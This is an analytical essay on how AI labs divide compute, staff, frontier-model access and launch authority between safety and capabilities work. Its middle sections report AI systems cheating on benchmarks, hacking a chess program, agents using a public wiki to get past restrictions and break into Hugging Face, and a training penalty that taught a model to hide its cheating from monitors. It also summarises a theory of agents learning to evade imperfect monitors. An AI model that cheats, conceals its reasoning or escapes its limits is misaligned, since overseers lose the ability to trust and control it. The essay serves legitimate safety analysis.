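The elasticity of substitution measures how easily one input can replace another. It is 0 when the inputs work only in fixed proportions, as in the example of the 50 researchers, and 1 in Greenblatt's formula. Above 1, a lab can still make substantial progress with plenty of one input and little of the other. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of 2.58 for AI companies when they counted all research compute. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, when they instead counted experiments near the scale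 of the largest models.

These estimates cover AI research in general, and Whitfill and Wu warn that growth in training compute over time explains much of the variation in their data. They also treat all researchers as equally able, a serious limitation if the worry is a shortage of exceptional ones. Still, something similar may well hold for safety. A lab can use more people to make up for fewer chips, or the reverse, if researchers can study a danger on small models, but hiring more people without giving them chips achieves little if they need experiments on the biggest models.

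### Yudkowsky's case against money

Some people think safety research is short of talent and ideas, which money can't buy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made an extreme version of this argument in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. He thinks the field is nowhere near being able to make an AI much smarter than people without it killing everyone. By his account, almost everyone in AI safety works on problems where they can appear to succeed, publish a paper and get funding, and the field can't tell real progress from apparent progress. He therefore expects that a billion dollars would produce "mostly noise" and drown out what little progress there was.

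Yudkowsky didn't think that hiring brilliant people from other fields, even at $5 million each, would solve this. Many of them made their names in fields where it quickly becomes clear whether a result is good, and they might do worse without that feedback. They probably wouldn't know where the real difficulties were, and the people paying them couldn't tell good work from bad. He allowed that very talented people had a better chance than most, especially if they were young and interested and had done the reading. His May 2025 revision, MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, keeps the claim about the billion dollars but omits the passage about hired geniuses. He may not have changed his mind, since the revision shortens that whole part of the essay.

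His argument depends on how well the field can recognize good work. Suppose researchers write 10 good papers and 90 worthless ones a year, and reviewers accept 80% of the good papers and 20% of the worthless ones. They accept 26 papers, of which 8, or 31%, are good. If new money adds 900 worthless papers and no good ones, they accept 206, and only 4% of those are good. If reviewers still accepted 80% of the good papers but only 1% of the worthless ones, 45% of the accepted papers would be good even with the extra 900.

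The assumption that money adds no good papers is harsh, and Yudkowsky gives no data for it. It also fits poorly with another part of his essay, where he writes that in a world likely to survive, half of the people going into string theory would have gone into AI alignment (getting an AI to have the goals its designers intend) instead and made real progress. He seems to believe that people outside the field could help, and that the difficulty is finding them and judging their work.

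### What safety teams say they lack

MATS Research, which trains new AI safety researchers, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. Its main finding was a shortage of senior people who can supervise others, which limits hiring even at organizations that have the money. It judged that "research taste", the ability to pick promising directions and set priorities without constant guidance, was perhaps the most essential skill and the hardest to develop.

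Money can relieve this kind of shortage, but slowly. If each senior researcher can supervise four juniors, a lab with ten senior researchers can take on only 40 juniors this year, even if it has the budget for 100. In five years it might have room for more, once some of the 40 can supervise people themselves.

Other surveys give a more mixed picture. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Barnes, 2025) reports on a survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organizations by Barnes and Benjamin Todd. Respondents had most trouble finding people who could build an organization, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Barnes found the answers encouraging, because applicants didn't need ten years of experience or a rare specialty. BlueDot's undated survey, *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs*, found that managers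 mostly wanted people who could lead work independently, which is closer to what MATS Research heard.

All these surveys were about hiring, so a shortage of chips was unlikely to come up. The samples are small, and MATS Research describes its findings as impressions rather than a quantitative study. The organizations behind the surveys also train or advise people who want safety jobs, which gives them a reason to look for gaps that training could fill. Many of the employers were nonprofits or think tanks, whose needs may differ from those of a frontier lab.

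MATS Research heard of some larger organizations that clearly had the capacity to grow but couldn't because of internal limits on headcount, which their own managers could have lifted. A lab in that position can't blame its low safety share on a shortage of talent.

Anthropic's own researchers partly support the argument that talent and ideas, rather than money, limit safety work. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that human researchers are the bottleneck in alignment, and that they have "far more exciting research directions than researchers" to pursue them. If so, the field is short of people but not ideas, though Yudkowsky could reply that the directions that excite the field aren't the ones that matter. One of the co-authors, Jan Leike, complained of too little compute when he left OpenAI in 2024. His two statements are compatible, since the limiting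 input can differ between labs and change within a couple of years.

### How money could still help

A shortage of compute can look like a shortage of ideas. Wen and colleagues found that methods using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) mostly failed on their small models, and they think such methods might work on more capable ones. A team with only enough compute for small experiments might therefore discard a good idea, and its managers might then conclude that the team had no use for more chips.

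A lab can also add safety staff without finding exceptional new talent. According to MATS Research, frontier companies fill jobs that turn safety ideas into production systems mostly with their own engineers, who already know the company's code. A lab that wanted more of this work could quickly move people from other teams, though they would have to stop what they were doing there.

High pay, prestige and the promise of plenty of compute could attract people to safety research posts who would otherwise work on capabilities. Yudkowsky's objection doesn't rule this out, because some of these people already understand modern AI very well. Nobody knows how many good researchers a given raise would attract, or how many would do equally good work on problems with slower feedback. But a shortage of safety researchers is partly the result of earlier budgets. If a lab routinely refuses its safety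 team's requests for chips, ambitious researchers will go elsewhere, and the lab can then truthfully report that it has few safety researchers who need chips.

### Buying research labor from AI

If AI agents can do safety research, a lab that is short of researchers can make up for it by buying compute. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a test of this by Wen and colleagues. The task was "weak-to-strong supervision", in which a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for people supervising AIs smarter than themselves. The stronger model scores 0 if it does no better than its teacher, and 1 if it does as well as it would have with correct answers to learn from.

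Two researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and scored 0.23. Nine copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five more days, proposing ideas, running experiments and sharing results and code. They scored 0.97 after a combined 800 hours, at a cost of about $18,000, or $22 per agent-hour.

The comparison somewhat favors the agents, because they had the researchers' code to start from, many more working hours, and unlimited attempts at the test. They also cheated. Some, for example, worked out test answers by changing one at a time and watching whether the score rose. Anthropic disqualified the cheating it detected, but Wen and colleagues hadn't predicted any of the tricks.

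The best method carried over fairly well to new kinds of question, scoring 0.94 on math and 0.47 on coding. The second-best scored 0.75 on math and made coding performance worse. The team then tried one method on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training systems, and found an improvement of half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. Anthropic describes this in its summary as the agents' most effective method, but Wen and colleagues identify it in their technical report as one that had scored 0.78. So the team may never have tested the top method at that scale. One failed transfer doesn't show that the other methods would fail, but a lab can't assume that a method with a high score on small models will make its products safer.

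Transfer worked better in a follow-up experiment. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten failures that public benchmarks already measure, such as deception and telling users what they want to hear. For each failure, five copies of Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours inventing and testing ways to retrain a small model. Their best methods reduced all ten failures, and the gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger.

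Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each proposing methods for seven of the failures, and the agents beat the best human idea on every one. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts. The price difference is still large enough to matter, since an agent's use of the model costs about $4 an hour and a researcher costs $150. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their scores, so for failures like these, neither ideas nor the labor to carry them out seem to be especially scarce any more.

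### How well AI spends its experiments

Money can buy more than quantity from AI. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well models choose experiments and interpret the results, which is part of the research taste that MATS Research found so hard to develop in people. The eight open-ended AI research tasks included selecting training data and making a model resist adversarial prompts. The model or person under test decided what to try, and the same coding agent always carried it out, so differences in programming skill mattered little. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100 chip.

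Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt at each task as the standard. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute, though this estimate is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At 2.3 times the efficiency, a model would need about 17 hours to reach a score that took the expert all 40. An average run cost $282 with the model and $9,123 with an expert, including the expert's pay.

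Two labs with the same safety share could therefore learn very different amounts from it. A team that chose its experiments 2.3 times as efficiently would need less than half the computing time to get the same results, at least when running them one after another, as in Jaffe and Sherburn's tests. Models are also quickly getting better at choosing experiments. The best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, although the quality of their final results, regardless of compute used, has doubled only about every 15 months.

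Capabilities teams can buy the same labor. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 studying whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's central estimate that the company was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Estimates range from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how the benchmarks are analyzed. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative (METR, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, 2026).

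Tadepalli thinks 80% is too high because a lab has a strong reason to give researchers more compute when AI makes them more productive. Accounting for this brings AI's part below half. His argument also applies to safety teams. If agents let each of the 50 researchers in the first example use 400 units of compute instead of 100, the team could use 20,000 units, and the 5,000 that used to be enough would limit its work. A safety share that was generous in 2024 could therefore be far too small in 2026 even if no one cut it.

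### Choosing problems and judging answers

In all of these experiments, people had already chosen the problem, and the agents could usually check their progress against a score. TasteVal gives some idea of how agents perform without a score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of the tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. With only four tasks, the drop could be due to chance. The experts also never attempted the harder version, so their efficiency might have fallen too.

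They also looked for originality. Of 540 final submissions from 18 models, most tuned or combined known methods, some modified one, and none contained a component new to the literature. None of the human submissions contained one either, so this is weak evidence that AI can't supply ideas. Apparently, either the tasks didn't call for that kind of invention or 40 hours of computing wasn't enough to make it worthwhile.

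Nobody has yet shown that models are good at deciding which safety research to do. Baig, Joren and Benton tested this in *TASTE* by giving models 92 pairs of research proposals and asking them to pick the one in each pair that experienced safety researchers preferred. The best model was right 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic estimates that people agreed with the benchmark's answers 77% of the time.

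The human figure should be read with some care, because the experts agreed only 53% of the time in their first ratings and did better after discussing the proposals. In an online discussion of *TASTE*, a reader objected that the models couldn't do the same. The 53% may be more interesting than the models' scores, since it fits Yudkowsky's complaint that the field can't recognize good work. But a model wrote all the proposals, so many pairs may have been close in quality. Experts may also disagree about a plan but agree about its results.

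Even very good agents can speed up research only so much if people still have to do part of it by hand. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists this among the possible bottlenecks in AI research. Suppose a researcher spends 80% of her time writing code and running experiments, and 20% choosing problems and checking conclusions. If agents make the first part ten times faster, she gets through about 3.6 times as much research. If they make it instantaneous, she gets through five times as much, and spending more on agents can't increase that.

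Anthropic expects the main bottleneck to become evaluation, the work of setting up tests whose results people can trust. Chen and colleagues found that agents given a single benchmark to improve didn't produce methods that worked elsewhere, so each danger needs several good benchmarks. Building them takes experienced people, whom safety teams already find hardest to hire. MATS Research also heard that senior engineers get much more out of AI programming tools because they notice badly designed code. Cheap AI labor may therefore make senior researchers scarcer relative to the work they have to do.

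There may be no trustworthy score for the dangers that worry Yudkowsky most. A lab can count how often a small model gives in to a flattering user, but it can't safely find out by trial and error whether an AI much smarter than its makers is deceiving them. Wen and colleagues hope a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would let agents learn to judge work that has no simple score. The weak result on Claude Sonnet 4 suggests they don't have that solution yet.

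### Reading a low or a high share

If Yudkowsky is right, it hardly matters whether safety gets 6% or 33% of a lab's research compute. A lab might give safety a low share because it is realistic about what research can achieve, while a high share might go to work that gives the lab a false sense of safety. A lab that agreed with him and still kept building stronger models could hardly use the lack of good ideas as an excuse, because he sees that lack as the reason to stop.

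If a shortage of senior researchers limits safety work, a low share of compute does not indicate neglect, provided the lab hires every able person it can find and trains more. Safety's share of experienced staff would then be more informative than its share of compute. A high share of compute could mean that machines sit idle or that nobody has time to interpret the experiments.

Where compute is the limiting input, a low share means the lab does less safety research, and critics are right to complain. The lab can check whether compute is the limit with a small trial, giving its safety teams 20% more compute for three months and seeing whether they learn more. Higher usage alone wouldn't show this, because almost any team can find a use for extra chips.

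AI agents make it harder to justify giving safety a low share of resources, at least for dangers that researchers can measure. Anthropic may have spent roughly $300 million on safety compute in the third quarter of 2026. One percent of that would pay for more than 160 experiments that each cost as much as the one with nine Claudes. The company would probably have more trouble finding 160 safety problems on which results can be scored reliably than paying for the experiments.

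## Whether safety research needs frontier capabilities work

Besides people and chips, a safety team needs models to study. Anthropic has argued since 2023 that some of these models have to be among the most capable, and that a lab that cares about safety should therefore help build them. If so, part of a lab's capabilities spending is a cost of its safety research, and a lab that takes safety seriously could still have a low safety share.

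### The argument for building

The argument comes from Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), an essay on why people who worried about advanced AI had started a company to develop it. It has four premises:

1. Some of the worst dangers appear only in the most capable models.
2. Researchers need access to such models to study these dangers.
3. Only a lab that builds such models can give them enough access.
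4. A lab can't build such models without doing capabilities work.

Hardly anyone would dispute that building a frontier model takes capabilities work, so the argument depends on the rest.

Anthropic argued that the worst dangers appear only in very capable models, because large models can differ from small ones in sudden and unpredictable ways and some problems might arise only when AI comes close to human ability. It also argued that some safety methods work only on large models, such as debate, in which models argue against each other to help a person judge their answers. And if large models turn out to be very dangerous, Anthropic expected that only work on them would produce convincing evidence of it.

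Later experiments give this some support. Anthropic's team of nine Claudes found several training methods, one of which worked well on small models but made no measurable difference to the much larger Claude Sonnet 4. In another experiment, training OpenAI models to cheat on fairly harmless tasks made them cheat more on harmful ones, and the effect was larger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1 mini. However, the methods that Anthropic's agents found for reducing ten common failures also worked on larger models.

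Anthropic also planned to do some of its most worrying research on small models. To learn how traits such as deception might arise, it proposed deliberately training them into models too weak to be dangerous, and it ruled out doing this with models capable of serious harm. The evidence better supports a more modest premise, that safety researchers can do much of their work on small models but have to check important results on strong ones.

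### What outsiders can find out

Customers can give a model tasks and watch what it does. Anyone who has downloaded an open model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can also retrain the model and examine its inner workings. Only the developer and outsiders it gives access to can study unreleased models, records of how training changed a model, and the full written reasoning that labs often hide or summarize.

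Researchers can make some striking findings with only ordinary access to released models. The outside group Palisade Research told models to win at chess against Stockfish, a program they couldn't beat fairly. *You cannot allow an AI to break the law* (Ward 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 cheated by hacking the game's software in 88% of its runs, and that the earlier o1-preview tried to in 36% of its 123 runs. Palisade could see that the models cheated, but not what in their training had led them to do it.

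In another case, outsiders found a problem without access to the model. *Import AI 472*, a newsletter by one of Anthropic's co-founders (Clark, 2026), reports that researchers found 18,000 posts on a German wiki from agents that identified themselves as OpenAI's. The agents were supposed to look things up online without posting anything, but they got around this limit and used the wiki to share answers and ways past their restrictions. The researchers say the posts nearly stopped a day after OpenAI found out, so the company seems to have known before the public did. OpenAI later acknowledged the incident and said it was working out when to share such cases. A lab's full access to its models adds little to what others know about safety if the lab doesn't share its findings.

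Outsiders can also study training if they have models they can retrain. IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes a team that used reinforcement learning on several kinds of model, including some that write out their reasoning, and tracked how well each model did its task and how often it cheated. Experiments on DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model, have shown that whether a model games a task depends partly on how closely it believes people are watching.

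Theoretical safety research doesn't require any model. *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning* (Baum, 2026) analyzes an agent that earns reward for completing a task and loses some if an imperfect monitor catches it breaking a safety rule. Training favors breaking the rule whenever the extra reward from doing so exceeds the expected penalty.

Suppose breaking the rule earns an extra 5 points, the penalty is 20, and the monitor catches one violation in five. The expected penalty is only 4 points, so the agent learns to break the rule. If further training makes it better at hiding, and the monitor catches only one in ten, the expected penalty falls to 2 points and the agent gains more by breaking the rule. Baum concludes that more training can make such an agent less safe. But a lab can't learn from theory alone how often its own model will behave this way.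 Baum also started from a real incident involving frontier models, in which OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, in July 2026.

Other findings did require a lab's help. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) studied reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating. They taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks that Anthropic uses to train its products. When the model learned to cheat on these tasks, it could also start to misbehave badly in other ways. An outsider could run a similar experiment with invented tasks, but critics could object that no real lab trains its models like that. Co-author Ryan Greenblatt works at Redwood Research rather than Anthropic, so at least one outsider could take part as a guest.

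Researchers may also need a lab's help to read a model's reasoning. Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, showed that the weaker model GPT-4o could catch OpenAI's o3-mini cheating at programming by reading its reasoning. OpenAI and the outside evaluator Apollo Research have both published a passage in which a model considers breaking an instruction not to write code, reasons that a monitor might notice, and decides to obey. Someone who saw only the final answer would think the model had simply followed the instruction.

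### Google's training accident

Google's most useful recent finding of this kind came from a mistake. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, October 2026) disclosed that a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied by accident to a model's written reasoning during training. Google tries not to penalize this reasoning, because the model may just learn to hide its cheating.

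To estimate the effect, Google analyzed a small training run that wasn't part of any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, shows that the model learned to hide some of its cheating. Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by words associated with cheating, fell by 61%. Signs of cheating in the model's solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a similar run without the penalty on its reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change.

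If the number of shortcuts rose by the same 26%, every 100 shortcuts early in training became 126 by the end. Those taken silently would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those the model mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. A monitor that counted suspicious words would have shown a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

An outside research team could probably have discovered this effect. A customer couldn't have, because finding it took full reasoning from several stages of training. But the effect showed up even in a small training run, so a team with an open model and a modest amount of compute could have applied the same penalty on purpose and compared the result with a copy trained without it. The team would also have had a reason to try, since Baker and colleagues had already named the risk in their paper's title. Only someone with access to Google's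 records, however, could have discovered that Google had made the mistake or checked whether it had affected any of the company's products.

Sometimes researchers have access to a model but lack a good test. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning, which matters because such a model could more easily hide its plans. Even Google, which had full access to the model, didn't know this when it released it, because the benchmark that measures the ability didn't exist yet.

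The findings required very different kinds of access:

| Finding | Models | Access needed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models cheat at chess | o3, o1-preview | Public interface | Ward |
| Agents use a wiki to get around restrictions | OpenAI agents | Public traces on the web | Clark |
| Some training environments teach cheating | Several kinds | Models that researchers can retrain | IBM Research |
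| A weaker model can catch a stronger one cheating | GPT-4o, o3-mini | Full written reasoning | Baker and colleagues |
| Learning to cheat can cause wider misbehavior | A pretrained model | Anthropic's real training tasks | MacDiarmid and colleagues |
| A penalty on reasoning hides cheating | A model in a small run | Reasoning and training records | Google |

These are a few important examples rather than a random sample, and labs may keep quiet about what they find in unreleased models. Still, the two findings that depended most on private access, from Anthropic and Google, came from researchers who could see or use a lab's training process, and neither seems to have required the world's most capable model.

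### From access to building

Someone has to build a frontier model before anyone can study it, but it doesn't have to be the safety researchers' employer. Anthropic wrote that safety research required an institution able to "work with large models", but an institution can do that with models another company built. If other labs are already building frontier models, safety researchers could ask to study those. If nobody is, a safety-minded lab that builds the first one creates the danger it wants to study, though it may also give people an earlier warning.

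The case for building frontier models is therefore strongest when rivals are going ahead anyway and won't let safety researchers in. Rivals have reasons to refuse, such as protecting trade secrets and avoiding embarrassment. Anthropic also wanted to put safety findings into real systems quickly, which outsiders can't do. An outside team that discovered Google's mistake could tell Google, but only Google could fix the training run. This is a good reason for every frontier lab to have its own safety team, but a weaker reason to start another frontier lab.

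Safety researchers at a company that builds frontier models may still not get enough compute. By most accounts, OpenAI's Superalignment team couldn't get the compute it wanted.

### Outside evaluators and older models

A lab can give outsiders much of an employee's access by letting them work inside the company. Anthropic has said it will do this with evaluators from several organizations. Google's report on Gemini 4 Argon includes independent testing for chemical and biological weapons, hacking and harmful manipulation. But evaluators would need to see training runs, not just finished models, to find something like the training accident.

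Outside researchers would also need to be free to publish. Anthropic, for example, redacted much of the evidence behind METR's study of the company's research. Some of that secrecy may be reasonable, but researchers who depend on a lab's permission may also avoid awkward questions. A law that guaranteed access would help, and it would weaken the case for a safety lab to build its own frontier models.

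Another option is to give outsiders full access to older models. Anthropic's essay warned that researchers stuck with models "far behind the frontier" would make progress much more slowly. How much this matters depends on how quickly a danger turns into harm:

time for research = time from the danger's first appearance to serious harm − delay in access

If a form of deception first appears in January and first causes serious harm a year later, outsiders who get the model after six months have six months to work on the problem, while those who get it after a year have no time left. Delayed access also would not have helped prevent the attack on Hugging Face, because the agents did the damage while they were being tested.

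For problems that develop slowly, older models are more useful than Anthropic's warning suggests. A model from early 2025 is far behind the frontier in late 2026, but it is more capable than anything Anthropic could study when it published the essay in March 2023. Research that required a frontier model in 2023 may therefore be possible with an older model today.

### The belief in staying ahead

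Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, also gives a reason unrelated to access. In a reply to Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, he writes that Anthropic tries to start a "race to the top" by showing that a company can develop AI responsibly, and that this is far more effective if the company is at the frontier (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*). In support, he lists safety decisions that cost Anthropic money.

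He may be right about influence. Even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique, accepts that Anthropic has probably improved some of its rivals' safety practices and that commercial success helps it influence policy. But the research argument requires a strong model to study, while the influence argument requires a company successful enough that rivals care what it does and might copy it. Calvin had also objected to an Anthropic remark that "you can't do safety from second place". By Mowshowitz's account, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled this better. Taken literally, the remark is wrong, since Palisade Research did useful safety research without competing to build frontier models.

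Critics saw early on that a safety lab could speed up the race. In *Anthropic - Core Views on AI Safety*, his notes on Anthropic's essay, Matuschak objected that the essay didn't address the strong incentives Anthropic's founders, funders and employees would have to accelerate, or how other labs would react.

Shaya Zarkesh saw some of these incentives from inside Anthropic. He joined in October 2024, worked on reinforcement learning for models that operate computers, and later led a team that built tools for the company's researchers. He quit in about August 2026, partly because he was no longer sure that the world was better off with Anthropic in it. In November he wrote an open letter to his former colleagues.

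In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) accepts that Anthropic's founders were sincere and that the company attracts people who want to do good, but he thinks this is part of the problem. People who believe their company is more responsible than its rivals have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, and they can justify compromising on safety for that reason. He was disturbed by how strong a case anyone needed to make for a decision that might cause Anthropic to fall behind.

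He writes that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all, later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up its advance, and eventually came to see pushing toward AI that improves itself as desirable. He believes the company has significantly accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, by putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and by helping Chinese developers, who can train their own models on the outputs of Anthropic's.

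Zarkesh also worries that Anthropic has an incentive to think badly of its competitors, because trusting them would make it harder to justify its own speed on safety grounds. That could make the company more reluctant to accept a fair agreement to slow down. Its rivals can reason the same way about Anthropic. According to The Algorithmic Bridge, a newsletter, OpenAI was founded to stop DeepMind from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and xAI to stop Anthropic. This account is simplified, but it shows that every lab can give the same reason for racing, so that reason shouldn't persuade outsiders to trust any particular lab.

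The letter is good evidence of how at least one senior employee experienced the company's decisions. It is much weaker evidence of how far Anthropic sped up the race, because Zarkesh doesn't estimate how fast AI would have advanced without Anthropic. He also credits the company with valuable safety research and with real sacrifices, such as bringing in outside evaluators and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work.

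### Training on human feedback

In the argument for building, capabilities work is a drawback that a lab accepts in order to do safety research, but some work advances both capabilities and safety. A well-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of a model's answers and choose the ones they prefer. Developers use these choices to train a second model to predict which answers people will like, and then train the first model to produce answers that the second one scores highly. The resulting model follows instructions better, is less likely to say something harmful, and is much easier to sell.

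People in AI safety have long argued about whether developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) was really safety research. Anthropic said in its essay that it was. Several of its later safety methods grew out of RLHF, and a more honest model is more useful as an assistant in safety research. Anthropic also hoped that developers would invest more in safety if it made their products more valuable. But a lab that pays for something because it expects a profit hasn't given anything up for safety, even if the public benefits. RLHF can also make a model look safer than it is because, as Anthropic noted, people may reward misleading advice when they don't notice the problem.

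Such work can have a huge effect on a ratio of safety to capabilities. Suppose a lab has 100 units of research compute and uses 60 for pure capabilities work, 6 for pure safety work and 34 for work that serves both:

| How the lab counts the 34 units | Safety | Capabilities | Safety per unit of capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| As capabilities | 6 | 94 | 0.06 |
| Not at all | 6 | 60 | 0.10 |
| Half as each | 23 | 77 | 0.30 |
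| As safety | 40 | 60 | 0.67 |

The highest ratio is more than ten times the lowest, and none of these rules is right for every purpose. A regulator who wants to slow AI down should count the mixed work as capabilities. Someone who wants to know a lab's priorities should ask how much of the mixed work the lab would still do if that work made no money.

Anthropic's essay already separates capabilities research from "alignment capabilities", which covers new ways of making models helpful, honest and harmless, and from "alignment science", which tests whether those methods really work. RLHF belongs under alignment capabilities. If the company published compute figures for all three, readers could choose which to count as safety work, depending on their question. A separate figure for work that advances both safety and capabilities would be especially useful, because the 6% figure for July 2026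 left that work out.

### How much capabilities work the argument supports

Even if all four premises are true, they justify only as much capabilities work as safety researchers need to get access to strong models. A lab can study a model without releasing it, as Anthropic showed when it trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research instead of offering it to the public. Anthropic began to release Claude only when the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

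Anthropic could fairly reply that frontier training has since become far too expensive to fund without customers. This extends the argument to some commercial work, but the argument still doesn't show that the lab has to be first. A lab can study nearly all existing dangers by keeping up with the frontier. Pushing the frontier forward gives it access to new dangers partly by creating them.

An invented example shows where the argument runs out:

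| Lab's position | Capabilities spending | Dangers it can study | Gain per extra unit of spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months behind | 10 units | 60% | – |
| 6 months behind | 20 units | 80% | 2 points |
| 3 months behind | 35 units | 90% | 0.67 points |
| Level with the frontier | 60 units | 95% | 0.2 points |
| 3 months ahead | 100 units | 96% | 0.025 points |

Every unit of capabilities spending also does some harm by speeding up the race. If that harm cancels 0.5 points of the gain, the lab should stay three months behind. If it cancels only 0.1 points, the lab should match the frontier but not pass it. The real gains could be larger near the frontier, because a serious danger might appear suddenly in the strongest model, as Anthropic feared. Anyone who uses the argument to defend a particular level of spending therefore has to estimate both the gain and the harm.

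A lead could also give a lab time to fix problems before rivals reach the same level. According to CA23, Anthropic's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead for alignment research. But CA23 predicts that the lead will be less than a month. The nine Claudes needed only five days for their main experiment, so a lab might learn something in less than a month. It would be much harder to develop a fix, test it on a frontier model and get independent evaluators to confirm that it worked.

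The argument also gives labs an easy excuse. If a lab could count all its capabilities work as a cost of safety research, its safety share would be 100% whatever it did. Anthropic could strengthen its case by reporting how many of its safety projects used models, training tasks or records that outsiders couldn't have obtained. If the number were small, Anthropic would have to defend most of its capabilities spending on other grounds, such as its influence on rivals.

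## Decision authority: who inside a lab can delay or stop a model

A safety team can have strong models to study, plenty of chips and excellent researchers, and still make no difference if nobody acts on what it finds. Acting on a bad finding usually means delaying a launch, retraining a model or abandoning it, all of which lose the lab time and money. Decision authority is the recognised power to delay, change or stop the training or release of a model despite those losses. "Recognised" means that colleagues treat the decision as binding because of the position of the person who made it, even if they think it is wrong.

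### The parts of decision authority

Authority consists of several powers and protections, and a lab can grant some without the others:

| Part | What it means | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Access to information | Safety staff can see test results, training records and launch plans without the product team's permission | They learn about a problem after the launch |
| Required sign-off | A release can't go ahead until a named person or committee approves it | Approval becomes a formality |
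| Power to delay | Someone can hold a release back for a limited time | The time runs out before the tests finish |
| Power to veto | Someone can hold a release back indefinitely | Managers call the release a minor update that needs no review |
| Separate reporting line | The safety team's boss isn't responsible for launches | The boss is absent when managers plan launches |
| Protection from dismissal | Managers can't fire people for unwelcome findings | Managers give another reason |
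| Final say | The rules state who may overrule a safety decision | The person who wants the launch has the final say |

A lab that needs a committee's approval to release a model has to wait if the committee runs out of time to decide, but if the committee has only a veto, the release goes ahead. This difference matters most at a lab that releases models quickly, because its tests are more likely to be unfinished on launch day.

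A veto can still be useful even if the chief executive can overrule it. Executives know that a court may read a written objection after an accident, so they have a reason to take it seriously. Launching a dangerous model over such an objection would be embarrassing, but the chief executive could still do it.

Budget and headcount are separate from these powers, so an officer with no staff could hold a veto even if a team of 300 had no say over launches. Informal influence is harder to distinguish from authority because either can stop a model. One way to tell is whether the power stays with the position when the person leaves. OpenAI's Superalignment team lost its best advocate when Sutskever stopped coming to work, whereas a formal power over launches would have passed to his successor.

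### Authority compared with the budget

The argument for giving authority more weight than budget is that the people who decide on a launch may have reasons to ignore a warning. Suppose a month's delay would cost a lab $300 million and remove a 1% chance of a serious accident. The accident would cost the lab $10 billion and society as a whole, including the lab, $100 billion. The lab's expected loss from launching now is $100 million, which is less than the cost of the delay, so it does better to launch. But society would do better if the lab waited, because its expected loss is $1 billion.

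More money for testing wouldn't change the decision of an executive who counted only the company's losses, unless the new tests raised the estimated chance of an accident above 3%. A safety officer who counted everyone's losses and had the power to delay the model would delay it based on the evidence already available.

This doesn't show that authority always matters more. Since a lab has to detect a dangerous model before it can hold it back, the value of improving at either step depends on how well the lab does at the other:

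| Detected | Held back, of those detected | Stopped | Gain from detecting 1 point more | Gain from holding back 1 point more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 33% | 30% | 0.33 points | 0.9 points |
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 20% | 90% | 18% | 0.9 points | 0.2 points |

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate where the two sides disagree. People who want more authority for safety staff think labs find dangers and launch anyway, while those who want bigger safety budgets think labs would act on most dangers if they found them. No lab publishes the figures that would settle the disagreement.

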